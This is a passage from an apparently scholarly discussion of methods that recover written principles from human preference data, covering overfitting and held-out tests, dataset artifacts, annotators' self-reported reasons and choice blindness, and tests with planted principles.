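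The standard remedy is to choose principles on one set of pairs and measure their accuracy on another. In their study of biases, for example, Findeis and colleagues tested 400 candidate principles on 1,000 pairs, picked out the suspicious ones by hand, and then measured those on more than 13,000 pairs.

### Training scores and test scores

The table shows how much agreement fell when Clifford and colleagues moved from the training pairs to the test pairs. The figures are for the original algorithm's principles, averaged over three datasets and six models.

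| Combining rule | Training pairs | Test pairs | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.5% | 60.7% | 8.8 |
| Boosted trees | 68.8% | 61.3% | 7.5 |
| Judge model | 66.4% | 64.5% | 1.9 |
| Priority order | 65.2% | 60.1% | 5.1 |
| Single decision tree | 63.2% | 58.0% | 5.2 |

The majority vote had the highest score on the training pairs but lost almost half its advantage over chance on the test pairs. Some runs were much worse than average. On Chatbot Arena with GPT-4o-mini, for example, its score fell from 69.3% to 56.0%, just above the range that coin tosses usually produce on 400 pairs.

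The judge model's score can drop only slightly even when its principles don't generalise. The model's own preferences don't depend on the training pairs, so whatever they add to the score should be about the same on both sets. In the DeepSeek run above, where at least half of the principles never applied to a test pair, the judge model matched 67.3% of the training choices and 68.0% of the test choices. The majority vote over the same principles fell from 70.0% to 61.7%, which shows overfitting that the judge model's scores alone don't reveal.

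How researchers select principles also affects the gap between training and test scores. Clifford and colleagues build their lists greedily, adding one principle at a time to raise the majority vote's training score. In a separate comparison, whose figures differ slightly from those in the table, the greedy lists scored 70.5% on the training pairs and 61.5% on the test pairs, while lists chosen by the usual ranking scored 66.8% and 62.7%. They suggest that the greedy method may slightly overfit the training votes.

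A candidate's apparent improvement combines its real value with luck, so choosing the largest improvement favours lucky candidates. The greedy method makes this choice 30 times. Once the list contains a few broad principles, the remaining candidates have little real value to add, so luck matters more. Suppose a narrow principle applies to just two training pairs and corrects the current list's wrong verdicts on both. The greedy method will prefer it to a broad principle that corrects 30 verdicts and spoils 29. The usual ranking gives the narrow principle a score of only two, so it is unlikely to make the list.

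On AlpacaEval's 520 training pairs, ten such narrow principles would raise the score by 3.8 points, about as much as the greedy method's lead. They would rarely apply to new pairs, so the lead would disappear. The results for ICAI+, which discards very narrow candidates early, fit this explanation. With ICAI+, the greedy method led by only 1.4 points on the training pairs, and the two methods were level on the test pairs.

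Held-out pairs are more useful for checking a whole list of principles than for checking a single one. A principle with 4% coverage applies to about five of AlpacaEval's 128 test pairs, which is too few to confirm or reject it.

### Principles from nine and twelve choices

Findeis and colleagues studied two Chatbot Arena users who had made too few choices to set any aside for testing. The researchers wanted principles that would distinguish the two users, so they told the proposer model to avoid generic rules and tie each rule to the topic of the pair of responses.

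For the user with twelve choices, the highest-scoring list favours responses that avoid anachronistic errors, avoid "unrelated commentary on exercise perceptions" and provide context about the word "plagiarism". The lowest-scoring list includes a preference for clear and accurate explanations, which seems far more likely to matter in this user's next conversation. If a list is written from and scored on the same twelve choices, it can score well by describing those twelve conversations.

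The default judge had also missed only two of the first user's choices and one of the second's, so there was little left to explain. With nine choices, even a principle that applies to a single pair has 11% coverage, enough to pass the default cut-off.

Each user's lists worked less well for the other user. Findeis and colleagues take this as a sign that the lists captured individual differences, but overfitting would produce the same result. A rule about plagiarism won't help predict someone else's choices between stories, even if the two people have identical tastes. All three of the second user's lists that Findeis and colleagues print begin with avoiding "abrupt or incomplete endings", which makes that principle a more promising candidate. But it could come from one or two stories that a chatbot happened to cut short.

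Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that these lists may be overfitted. They consider this acceptable because they want to explain the choices in a particular dataset, not to build a model that generalises. This defence can work for an audit, because a chatbot trained on the dataset may learn even its accidental patterns. An auditor who measures a pattern on the entire dataset then doesn't need new pairs.

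The defence is weaker for personal lists. Saying that someone prefers stories with proper endings implies that they would probably choose such a story again, and only further choices can test that. The lists also fail as summaries. Although Findeis and colleagues describe their method as compression, these lists are longer than the original data. Twelve choices between two options contain at most 12 bits of information, while three short English sentences contain well over a hundred.

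Even with twelve choices, a partial test is possible. A researcher could recover principles from eleven of them, use those principles to predict the twelfth, and repeat this with each choice left out in turn. Findeis and colleagues estimate that one run of this experiment cost about $1.10, so twelve runs would cost about $13. Twelve predictions would give only a rough score, but each prediction would be for a choice that was not used to recover the principles.

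### How data collection ties features together

Splitting a dataset at random usually puts the same chatbots, topics and instructions in both halves. If any of these makes two features occur together, those features will also occur together in the test pairs.

Suppose annotators care only about accuracy, and the stronger of two chatbots gives the more accurate answer in 90% of pairs. One response in each pair uses bullet points, and in 80% of pairs it is the stronger chatbot's. "Select the response with bullet points" then has an accuracy of

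$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$$

The principle will score about 74% on any number of new pairs from these chatbots. In another dataset, the stronger chatbot might write mostly in plain prose and produce the bulleted response in only 20% of pairs. With the same annotators applying the same standards, the principle's accuracy would then be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%.

The choice of prompts can have a similar effect. *AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) used a language model to extract rules from UltraFeedback, which covers a wide range of topics, and from MT-Bench, a set of 80 demanding questions. The rules most distinctive of UltraFeedback emphasised conciseness and clarity, while those most distinctive of MT-Bench concerned step-by-step calculations, self-evaluation and complete code that keeps a web page's HTML, CSS and JavaScript separate. Wang and Xiong attribute the contrast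 to the prompts. The rule about code would presumably keep scoring well on new answers to the same questions, but it reflects MT-Bench's questions more than its annotators' general values. The prompts may not be the only cause, because people labelled MT-Bench and an AI model labelled UltraFeedback.

A recovered principle may restate the annotators' instructions rather than their own values. Findeis and colleagues recovered separate lists of principles from the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF and tested them by labelling new pairs. All the harmless lists included principles against promoting illegal actions, while the helpful ones often focused on a helpful tone and on engaging the user. Each kind of list outperformed the default judge on new pairs from its own part of the dataset but did not appear to transfer to the other part. The dataset's creators had defined the two tasks differently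 and, for the harmless part, had used prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

Features that seem to be about content can reflect length instead. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduces a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. The paper reports the features that differed most between chosen and rejected responses in the first 1,000 pairs of HH-RLHF. The researchers suspected that some of these were only proxies for length, and those features correlated much more strongly with the difference in length than did the features that seemed relevant to the annotators' task.

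Formatting also determines which preferences a dataset can show. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis and colleagues found that the use of bold and italics was relevant to 60% of the pairs in their arena data but only 2% in PRISM. Structured formatting was relevant to 71% of the arena pairs and 20% of the PRISM pairs. If a list of principles recovered from PRISM never mentions bold text, that therefore tells us almost nothing about whether PRISM's annotators like it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) also use sparse autoencoders, and they describe the preferences a dataset can measure separately from the preferences its annotators express.

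### The same principle in two datasets

Testing a principle on a dataset with different prompts, chatbots and annotators can expose these peculiarities. Findeis and colleagues measured the same principles on Chatbot Arena and PRISM, with GPT-4o-mini as the reader model. The numbers of pairs below are calculated from the coverage they report.

| Select the response that... | Accuracy on Chatbot Arena | Accuracy on PRISM |
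|---|---|---|
| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | 40.8% (about 520 pairs) | 58.0% (about 3,460 pairs) |
| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 57.1% (about 580 pairs) | 49.1% (about 2,340 pairs) |
| promotes divisive political statements | 52.2% (about 90 pairs) | 39.2% (about 490 pairs) |
| provides a numbered list format | 62.3% (about 2,330 pairs) | 71.6% (about 1,330 pairs) |
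| is overly general and vague | 26.8% (about 490 pairs) | 26.1% (about 1,730 pairs) |

PRISM's annotators tended to choose the more neutral response, while Chatbot Arena's tended to reject it. With this many pairs, chance is a very unlikely explanation for either result, so each would hold up on held-out pairs from the same dataset. The difference between the datasets on divisive statements is less certain, because the Chatbot Arena figure comes from only about 90 pairs.

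Mixing the datasets would hide the reversal. In a sample with 500 pairs from each, the neutrality principle would apply to about 231 PRISM pairs and 51 Chatbot Arena pairs, and its overall accuracy would be about 55%. This result would look like a mild general preference for neutrality, which describes neither dataset.

*Feedback Forensics* also reports that annotators in PRISM and in MultiPref, a dataset with votes from experts and non-experts, favoured more polite responses, while the arena data showed no such preference.

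### Interpreting success and failure

A principle that works across several datasets is unlikely to be an accident of one. The dislike of vague responses, for example, is about equally strong on Chatbot Arena and PRISM, which supports the claim that the pattern is real and widespread. But datasets can share peculiarities. If weaker chatbots tend to be both vague and wrong, annotators who care only about errors will reject vague responses in every dataset that includes such chatbots. Findeis and colleagues also used the same reader model throughout, so any misreading of "vague" would have recurred in each dataset.

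Failure to transfer is harder to interpret. The neutrality principle might reflect a quirk of the chatbots in one of the datasets, or it might hold for one dataset's annotators and not the other's. PRISM's creators sought varied participants, while Chatbot Arena's annotators are whoever visits the site. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics of preference learning, notes that PRISM treats differences between people as something to study, while other datasets treat them as noise. If the two groups' tastes differ, a principle that fails on Chatbot Arena could still describe the reasons of many people in PRISM.

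The same people might also want different things in different conversations. PRISM concentrates on values and controversial topics, and the neutrality principle applied to 46% of its pairs, compared with 10% on Chatbot Arena. Someone might welcome neutrality in an answer about abortion but find it evasive in one about which laptop to buy. In that case, the principle is missing a condition, such as "when the question is about a contested moral issue", and each dataset shows only part of what the person wants.

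Researchers could separate these explanations by asking some of PRISM's participants to judge Chatbot Arena pairs and some of Chatbot Arena's visitors to judge PRISM pairs. If both groups chose neutral responses in the PRISM pairs and rejected them in the Chatbot Arena pairs, the difference would come from the prompts and responses. If each group kept its own preference on both sets, the difference would come from the people.

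A cheaper check requires no new annotators, only a record of which chatbot wrote each response. With PRISM, which includes 21 language models, a researcher could recover principles from the pairs that don't involve a given model, test them on the pairs that do, and repeat this for each model. A principle that describes one chatbot's style would lose accuracy when that chatbot appears in only the training pairs or only the test pairs. The same procedure works with topics, or with annotators where the dataset identifies them.

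## Annotators' own explanations as a check

In a few datasets, annotators also wrote down why they chose as they did. Their explanations can help separate two principles that keep making the same predictions, which more choices from held-out pairs or other datasets cannot do. In the glooben pair, for example, the choice fits both a principle about detail and one about tone, but the annotator's explanation is about tone.

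What an explanation leaves out can also help narrow down an annotator's possible reasons. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, a paper on learning from such explanations, gives the example of someone who says they prefer a mushroom because of its colour and shape. This suggests that they don't care about its weight, which their choice between two mushrooms would not reveal on its own.

When several principles fit the preference data equally well, annotators' explanations can be used to choose between them only if the explanations are related to how the annotators actually chose. Psychologists have doubted this link for decades.

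### Principles drawn from written reasons

Bell and colleagues built Grounded Constitutional AI around annotators' written explanations. It works much like Inverse Constitutional AI, but its proposer model receives the annotator's justification along with the response pair and rewrites that justification as a general rule. In one HelpSteer2 pair, the user asks for an in-depth explanation of an unnamed topic. The annotator slightly preferred the response that outlined how it would explain the topic, and wrote that this plan was more structured and detailed. From this, the model derived principles about giving a clear outline and using specific information.

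The algorithm then clusters the candidates. Inverse Constitutional AI would keep one from each cluster at random, but here a language model summarises the five most central ones. A reader model votes on the preference pairs, and each principle receives the score

$$\frac{\text{correct votes}}{\text{pairs to which it applies} + 9}$$

The added 9 penalises principles that rarely apply, so a principle that is right on all nine pairs it applies to scores only 50%. For broader principles, accuracy matters much more than coverage. A principle that is right on 85% of 120 pairs scores 79%, while one that is right on 55% of 900 pairs scores 54%. The filter in Inverse Constitutional AI would rank the second principle higher.

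The algorithm therefore takes its candidate principles from annotators' written reasons and keeps those that predict choices accurately. If an annotator sincerely values thoroughness but often misjudges it, her reason may score badly. The score also pools everyone's choices, so a reason that only a minority of annotators share can drop out even if they described it correctly. The remaining principles have been rewritten twice from what annotators wrote.

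This process produces only half of the final list. The other half comes from a survey in which PRISM's participants described the principles they thought AI should follow, separately from their conversations with chatbots. A language model splits their answers into single statements, then a clustering method sorts the statements in a way designed to keep smaller groups represented. The statements have no choices attached, so the algorithm can't score them by how well they predict choices. It instead favours clusters whose statements closely resemble one another, as a rough sign of consensus. Bell and colleagues added this half because preference pairs rarely reveal concerns such as safety if the chatbots already behave well.

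### Which list people preferred

Bell and colleagues evaluated the method by comparing it with Inverse Constitutional AI, using each algorithm to produce ten principles from the same HelpSteer2 data. They showed both lists, in random order, to 51 people in the United States. The participants said which list they preferred for themselves and which for governing AI across the country. They then compared the lists on three qualities, including "consensus", which meant that a diverse community could reasonably accept the list.

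| Question | Preferred Grounded Constitutional AI | Preferred Inverse Constitutional AI | No preference | Share for Grounded, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 41 | 10 | 0 | 80% |
| Governing AI | 40 | 10 | 1 | 80% |
| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 | 96% |
| Coherence | 25 | 9 | 16 | 74% |
| Consensus | 25 | 10 | 16 | 71% |

These are clear majorities, although only about half the participants favoured the grounded list on coherence and consensus. But the participants were not the HelpSteer2 annotators, and nobody asked them which list better described those annotators' reasons. They might well have rejected an accurate list, because if annotators reward flattery, almost everyone else would dislike a principle that favours flattery, even though it describes the annotators correctly.

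The comparison also can't isolate the effect of using written reasons, because only the grounded list contains the survey principles. The printed list doesn't mark where each principle came from, but "Avoid providing false or harmful information to anyone" and "Act impartially and without bias" sound much more like survey answers than comments on particular responses. Safety-related words appear in 10.7% of the PRISM statements and 2.5% of the HelpSteer2 justifications, and fairness-related words appear in 11.5% of the PRISM statements and 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 justifications. Participants who explained their preference for the grounded list often mentioned factual accuracy, safety, ethics or fairness. One said it was more ethically based and the other list was more about style.

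The list from Inverse Constitutional AI is also more repetitive. Five of its ten principles favour detail, elaboration or explanation in slightly different words, so some people may have preferred the other list because it repeats itself less. A fairer test of written reasons would compare five principles derived from justifications with five derived from the same pairs without them, using the same summarising step for both.

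Bell and colleagues also asked 50 other people to rate principles one at a time, three from each list. Personal agreement averaged 4.44 out of 5 for the grounded principles and 4.57 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The only significant difference on any question was that people rated Inverse Constitutional AI's principles as fairer. Bell and colleagues conclude that a list is more than the sum of its parts, which may be true. But even the least popular of the 20 principles averaged 4.07 for personal agreement. People seem to agree with almost any sensible principle, so their agreement is weak evidence of which principles guide their choices.

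### Recovered features and annotators' explanations

Movva and colleagues came closer to testing recovered criteria against what annotators wrote. Their method uses 32 features per dataset, such as "uses emojis", to describe how the two responses in a pair differ. About four features are active in a typical pair, meaning the responses differ noticeably in those respects. The Community Alignment dataset includes explanations from some annotators, which the method never uses. For 5,000 pairs, a language model checked whether the explanation matched any of the active features.

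An active feature matched 60.4% of the explanations. When four randomly chosen inactive features replaced the active ones, 33.3% matched. If a third of unrelated explanations match by chance, then about 41% of all explanations match for some other reason, since 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.333 is roughly 0.60. Movva and colleagues call the result surprising, because explanations are often brief and people have trouble describing their own reasoning.

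However, a feature can be active without influencing the choice. The test therefore shows that annotators' explanations often mention real differences between the responses, but an invented explanation would also do this if the annotator had read both responses. Suppose the chosen response is both friendlier and longer. If an annotator chose it for its length but wrote "it was friendlier", the explanation would still count as a match. A stricter test would check whether the features annotators mention are also the ones that best predict their other choices.

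Explanations could be especially useful where a pattern suggests an implausible motive. In Community Alignment, a response that emphasised sustainability was 34 percentage points less likely to win, after accounting for length. Dislike of environmentalism seems an unlikely motive, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read some of the pairs and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. "Avoid mentioning sustainability" and "stay on topic" would fit many of the same choices, but if an annotator had written "I only asked for a cheap hotel", that would favour the second.

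### Reasons that nobody gave

When a dataset has no written explanations, researchers can generate some. Democratic ICAI does this by having language-model personas debate each comparison. Kingslin and colleagues tested the method on two sets of creative preferences, MuCE-Pref and LiTBench, and describe the result as a "more faithful preference structure".

The debate may well help, because several personas with different outlooks should suggest more possible reasons than a single guess. Literary preferences often depend on several considerations, so one short explanation is likely to miss some of them. But a larger pool of candidates also makes it more likely that some worthless principles will fit by chance.

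No persona made the choice, though, so a persona's argument that a story won because of its ambiguous ending is a hypothesis about the annotator, just like the single guess it replaces. Ten personas who mention the ending don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence, since their agreement may reflect the tendencies of one language model. The annotator's own comment about the ending could be mistaken, but it comes from the person who made the choice.

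### Endorsing a description of one's own preferences

Another option is to show people their inferred preferences and ask whether the inferences are right. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, did this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. For each topic, language models proposed reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condensed those reasons into ten dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films and "tradition adherence" for dilemmas.

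Each participant made 20 choices. In two of the three groups, the page followed each choice with three statements about what that choice seemed to reveal. One group could keep or remove each statement, while the other could move it to any of five levels, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". The researchers then built two models of each person, one from the choices alone and one that also used the person's edits. Participants compared summaries of the two models and rated a prediction from each. Positive numbers in the table mean that the model that used the edits did better.

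| Subject and type of edit | Change in accuracy on held-out choices | Preference for its summary | Preference for its prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 points | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | +2.3 points | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Films, keep or remove | −0.7 points | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Films, five levels | +2.6 points | +1.37 | +0.52 |

In the third row, the edits did not improve accuracy, and the small drop is consistent with no effect. Yet participants clearly preferred the summary based on the edits, a discrepancy that Wojtowicz and colleagues also point out. It could arise because someone who keeps the statement that they love emotional depth will recognise themselves in a summary that repeats it, even if they usually pick the action comedy. The comparison is imperfect because participants saw summaries made with settings fixed in advance, while the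 accuracy figures use settings tuned afterwards.

In the other three rows, participants' self-reports helped to predict held-out choices, which would be unlikely if the reports were pure invention. Some of the gain may have another source, because statements that participants leave unchanged also feed into the model. Someone who accepted every statement without reading it would still direct the model towards the three most prominent dimensions in each choice.

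The edits helped most when the model had only a few choices to learn from, and helped less as the number of choices grew. Nine or twelve recorded choices from a chatbot user are also few, so asking that user to correct a short list might improve the list considerably.

### Choice blindness

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977) is a famous challenge to self-report. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts one of their experiments, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and people described differences that did not exist. An annotator who habitually picks the first response could write equally sensible explanations.

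In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them why they had chosen the face now in front of them. According to Wu, participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness. In a later study of moral attitudes, participants noticed between a third and a half of the reversals.

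Wu adapted the experiment to preference data. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF. For ten of the pairs, participants then saw a new page with one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. For four of those ten, the response shown was the one they had rejected. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none.

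In one case, a user asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer that linked the name to Venus. After the swap, the page showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

That case is less typical than the 91% figure suggests. Wu classified all 200 justifications by the response they seemed to describe.

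| What the participant wrote | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the swap | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Described the response originally chosen | 69 (34.5%) | A comment on details that only the chosen response contained |
| Described the swapped response | 42 (21%) | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Too vague to tell | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

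Of the 111 justifications that were specific enough to trace and came from participants who missed the swap, 62% described the response the participant had actually chosen. Some of these participants may have barely looked at the new page and written from memory. If so, they missed the swap without inventing a reason for a choice they hadn't made. But remembering what a response contained doesn't prove that they chose it for that content.

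Wu also counted a justification as a detection only if the participant explicitly said that the wrong response was being shown, so criticising that response wasn't enough. Language models did the initial coding, which Wu then checked by hand. In a questionnaire afterwards, some participants described the swaps even though they hadn't objected to any during the task. Overall, 40% showed some sign of awareness.

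Participants may have had no strong preference in many of the choices, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Someone with no strong preference has little reason to notice a swap. This is a limitation of the experiment, but many real datasets also contain pairs of nearly equal quality.

Language models used as annotators have a related weakness. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine of them almost always corrected the mistake when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time in that condition, but 51.7% of the time when its first answer had contained only a choice. Six models still corrected the claim nearly every time without their earlier reasoning.

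### In defence of self-reports

Nisbett and Wilson thought people would report their reasons accurately when the real cause is easy to notice and seems a plausible reason for the choice. A glaring factual error meets both conditions. The order of the responses is neither easy to notice nor a plausible reason, and the same may be true of a slight difference in length.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports more generally in "Verbal Reports as Data" (1980). They argued that people can report fairly well what they are attending to while they work on a task, but are less reliable when they explain themselves afterwards. If they are right, researchers would learn more from annotators who think aloud as they compare two responses than from those who write down their reasons after deciding.

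A swap experiment also differs from ordinary annotation because the researcher deliberately asks participants to explain a choice they did not make. Participants have no reason to suspect a swap, and many people would trust a web page over their memory of one choice among twenty pairs. In normal annotation, the response on the screen is the one the person chose, and professional platforms often keep both responses visible, as Wu acknowledges. Choice blindness experiments therefore show that people can write convincing reasons for choices they never made, but they do not measure how often people write false reasons for their real choices.

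When annotators didn't notice that their choice had been swapped, their justifications were no different in length or timing from genuine ones, so a researcher couldn't filter out the invented explanations by discarding the short or hasty ones.

### How instructions shape explanations

Even a sincere explanation depends on what the annotator was asked to write about. In the HelpSteer2 example about explaining a topic, the justification has parts labelled "Helpfulness" and "Clarity", which suggests that the annotator was working through a set of criteria. Someone who simply enjoyed the response would have had to express this as a judgement about one of those criteria. Bell and colleagues' algorithm would then turn the language of the criteria into principles, much as lists recovered from HH-RLHF can restate that dataset's instructions.

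Researchers could test how guidelines affect annotators' explanations by giving two groups the same pairs but different guidelines. If the groups' explanations differed but their choices didn't, the guidelines would be shaping how people describe their choices. If both differed, the annotators might be applying different standards.

Asking for reasons may also change later choices. Wu cites experiments in which people later favoured the face they wrongly believed they had chosen, and in which people's voting intentions shifted after experimenters secretly reversed their answers to political questions. By analogy, an annotator who picks a response on a whim and writes that it was more detailed might start to look for detail, so that her explanation would become true of later pairs even though it was false for the first.

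### When a stated reason and a principle agree or conflict

Explanations can help decide between two principles that fit an annotator's choices equally well, even if the explanations aren't very reliable. Suppose one principle is about tone and the other is about detail. Suppose also that people who choose by tone mention tone in half their explanations, and people who choose by detail mention tone in a tenth of theirs. One explanation that mentions tone then makes the tone principle five times as likely relative to the detail principle. Another choice that both principles predict equally well wouldn't change their relative likelihood. But if the guidelines require everyone to comment on tone, both kinds of annotator will mention it equally often, and no number of such comments will help distinguish the principles.

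Agreement between an annotator's stated reason and a recovered principle is weaker evidence than it seems, because both may come from the same source. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by drawing on shared ideas about what makes such a choice sensible. They found that outsiders who were only told about a situation often guessed the same reasons that the people in it gave. A proposer model trained on human writing has presumably learned those ideas too. If the annotator and the model both give clarity as the reason a response won, both may be repeating a common explanation for such choices.

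To test for this, a researcher could recover a list of principles from each annotator's choices, then compare her explanations with her own list and with other people's. Community Alignment identifies its annotators, and many of them rated enough conversations to make this possible. If her explanations matched every list equally well, they would reflect only what people generally say about good responses. If they matched her own list better, her explanations and choices would both reflect something particular to her.

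A conflict between an annotator's explanation and a recovered principle doesn't necessarily mean that either is wrong. If an annotator writes that she wants thorough answers and the algorithm recovers "select the longer response", both can be right, since she may judge thoroughness by length. The conflict may also arise because the reader model applies the word "thorough" differently than she does.

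An annotator's choices are sometimes better evidence of what influenced her than her explanations are. If the order of responses is random and she picks the first one in 80% of pairs without ever mentioning order, her explanations leave out something that affects her choices. Few people would give position as a reason for preferring a response, so her not mentioning it isn't evidence that it had no effect.

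## Tests with known principles and altered responses

Researchers can't directly observe annotators' true reasons, so they can't check a recovered list of principles against them. They can, however, choose the principles themselves, label pairs of responses accordingly, and check whether the algorithm recovers those principles. Another test keeps the human annotators but alters the responses to find out which changes affect people's choices.

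### Planted principles

In 2024, Findeis and colleagues built three small datasets with planted principles. Each has 30 pairs, ten for each of three principles. The "orthogonal" principles favour cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream, matters on which people and language models should have no strong view on average. The "aligned" principles favour truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the "unaligned" dataset reverses their labels.

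| Dataset | With recovered principles | Default judge | Fine-tuned PairRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 86.7% | 37.8% | 100% |
| Aligned | 92.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Unaligned | 84.4% | 0% | 100% |

These scores are for the same 30 pairs that produced the principles. A high score on those pairs proves little, because PairRM, a small preference model with no written principles, matched every label after training on them (last column).

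A match between the recovered principles and the planted ones would be better evidence. Findeis and colleagues compared the lists by reading them, and report that they often correspond closely. The best orthogonal list favours cats and lemon ice cream, as planted, but two of its five principles favour blue, although the planted rule was supposedly to prefer green over blue.

The labels almost certainly favoured blue, which means the paper's description reverses the colours. The best run matched 29 of the 30 labels, but a judge following the two principles about blue would have got about ten pairs wrong if the labels had favoured green. If the description is reversed, the algorithm found the right rule, but whoever made the comparison by eye missed the contradiction.

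Some of the planted rules were also impossible to identify. In all ten truthfulness pairs, the question is what the capital of the US is, and every false answer argues for Paris. The best unaligned list includes "select the response that provides incorrect details about the US capital", which fits those ten pairs as well as a general preference for falsehood would. The dataset contains no other falsehoods that could distinguish the two rules.

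A reader also cannot tell from a list how many principles were planted. On the orthogonal dataset, average agreement was 52% with a list of one principle, 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. Three good principles should have been enough for 100%, so the shorter lists must often have omitted a rule or included a badly worded version of it.

If a single principle settles its own ten pairs correctly and the judge guesses on the other twenty, as instructed, agreement should be about 67%. None of the six runs exceeded 57%. The judge may have relied on its usual preferences instead of guessing, since those match only 38% of these labels.

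Henneking and Beger built preference pairs from five principles in the original Constitutional AI paper. They had GPT-4o rewrite 150 rejected responses from the harmless part of HH-RLHF, each to follow one of the principles, and used the rewrites as the chosen responses. A judge model given lists of principles recovered from 100 pairs matched 92% to 94% of the labels on the other 50, depending on the version of the algorithm.

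An irrelevant list, including the rule about cats and dogs, still reached 62.5%. Henneking and Beger suspect that the judge was reluctant to pick harmful responses whatever its instructions were. Another problem is that GPT-4o rewrote only the chosen response in each pair, so a principle that merely described GPT-4o's style could predict the held-out labels without resembling any of the five planted principles.

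Henneking and Beger also had a language model rate from 1 to 10 how closely each recovered list resembled the planted one. The original algorithm scored 5.0, their two versions 5.0 and 5.4, and the irrelevant list 2.2. The planted list scored only 5.8 when compared with itself, so the ratings are too unreliable to show that the recovery was nearly complete, even though the recovered lists scored close to 5.8. They raise this concern themselves.

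Planting known principles in the data also allows more objective checks. One version of their method puts similar preference pairs into groups of three before it proposes a principle. Because they knew which principle lay behind each pair, they could confirm that at least two of the three pairs in each of the five best groups shared a principle.

### When the planted principles overlap

Kostolansky's method failed a harder test. He used a language model to relabel 10,000 ordinary pairs from HH-RLHF. The model picked the less harmful response in half of the pairs and the more helpful response in the other half. The method then had to sort the pairs into groups that separated most of those labelled for harmlessness from most of those labelled for helpfulness.

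Nearly every group was about half and half, whether he asked for two groups or twenty. With one of his two ways of representing the pairs as numbers, the groups instead partly reflected whether each pair came from the helpful or harmless half of HH-RLHF.

Kostolansky suggests two reasons. Sometimes the principle did not apply to the pair, so the label was close to arbitrary. In other pairs, both principles favoured the same response. If this happened in 70% of cases, 7,000 of the 10,000 labels would contain no information about which principle produced them, and a better algorithm would not help. He points out that two human annotators with different principles can also give a pair the same label.

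### Why failure is more informative than success

Planted principles are usually much easier to find than human motives. In the tests by Findeis and colleagues, one rule decided each pair, the two responses differed clearly on it, and the rule could be stated in a few words. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the responses, proposed the principles and judged the pairs, so the annotator and the reader model were unlikely to understand a word differently. A human annotator might want thoroughness but mistake length for it, favor warm answers, and be tired after dozens of pairs.

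A method that can't find clean, separate rules is therefore unlikely to untangle that mixture, but many methods that can find them will still fail on human data. Suppose that 95% of methods that work on human data would pass a planted test, and so would 80% of methods that don't. Passing would then multiply the odds that a method works by only about 1.2, while failing would divide them by four.

This reasoning assumes that the planted test is easier than the real task. Kostolansky's test may not have been easier in every respect, because he applied principles to pairs at random, while people presumably worry about harm mainly when a question raises it. His result is evidence against his clustering method, but it does not show that no other method could recover principles from mixed data.

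Researchers could also create harder cases, for example by telling a simulated annotator to choose the more thorough response but showing it only the word counts. Its choices would then follow length perfectly. An algorithm that recovered "select the longer response" would have found the pattern but missed the reason the annotator was given, and no algorithm could do better from the responses and choices alone.

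### Changing the responses

Experiments on human annotators can test the cause claim, that a feature affected what someone chose. Suppose a researcher writes a short and a padded version of response A, and tosses a coin to decide which version each annotator compares with response B. Because the assignment is random, differences in annotators' tastes and in topic balance out on average between the two groups. If the short version wins 45% of 300 comparisons and the padded version wins 57% of another 300, padding raises A's chance of winning by about 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

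Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the style of responses using instructions that annotators did not see. They asked five language models to summarise news, describe products and answer how-to questions. Some instructions told the models to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. Others asked for either technical language or the simple words one might use with a child.

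Three separate groups of crowdworkers together judged 1,500 responses. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked specific errors, and the third scored assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate the true error rate.

Assertive and complex responses received slightly higher quality scores, and cautious ones received the lowest. Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive responses. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, but the researchers' own check found fewer. Hosking and colleagues suggest that cautious responses contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

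Here, a feature seems to influence people without being their reason. An annotator may choose a confident answer because its confidence makes it seem accurate, without ever thinking of confidence as a merit. This is another possible explanation for why responses with "a definitive stance" did well on Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues thought their success might be a reaction against hedging.

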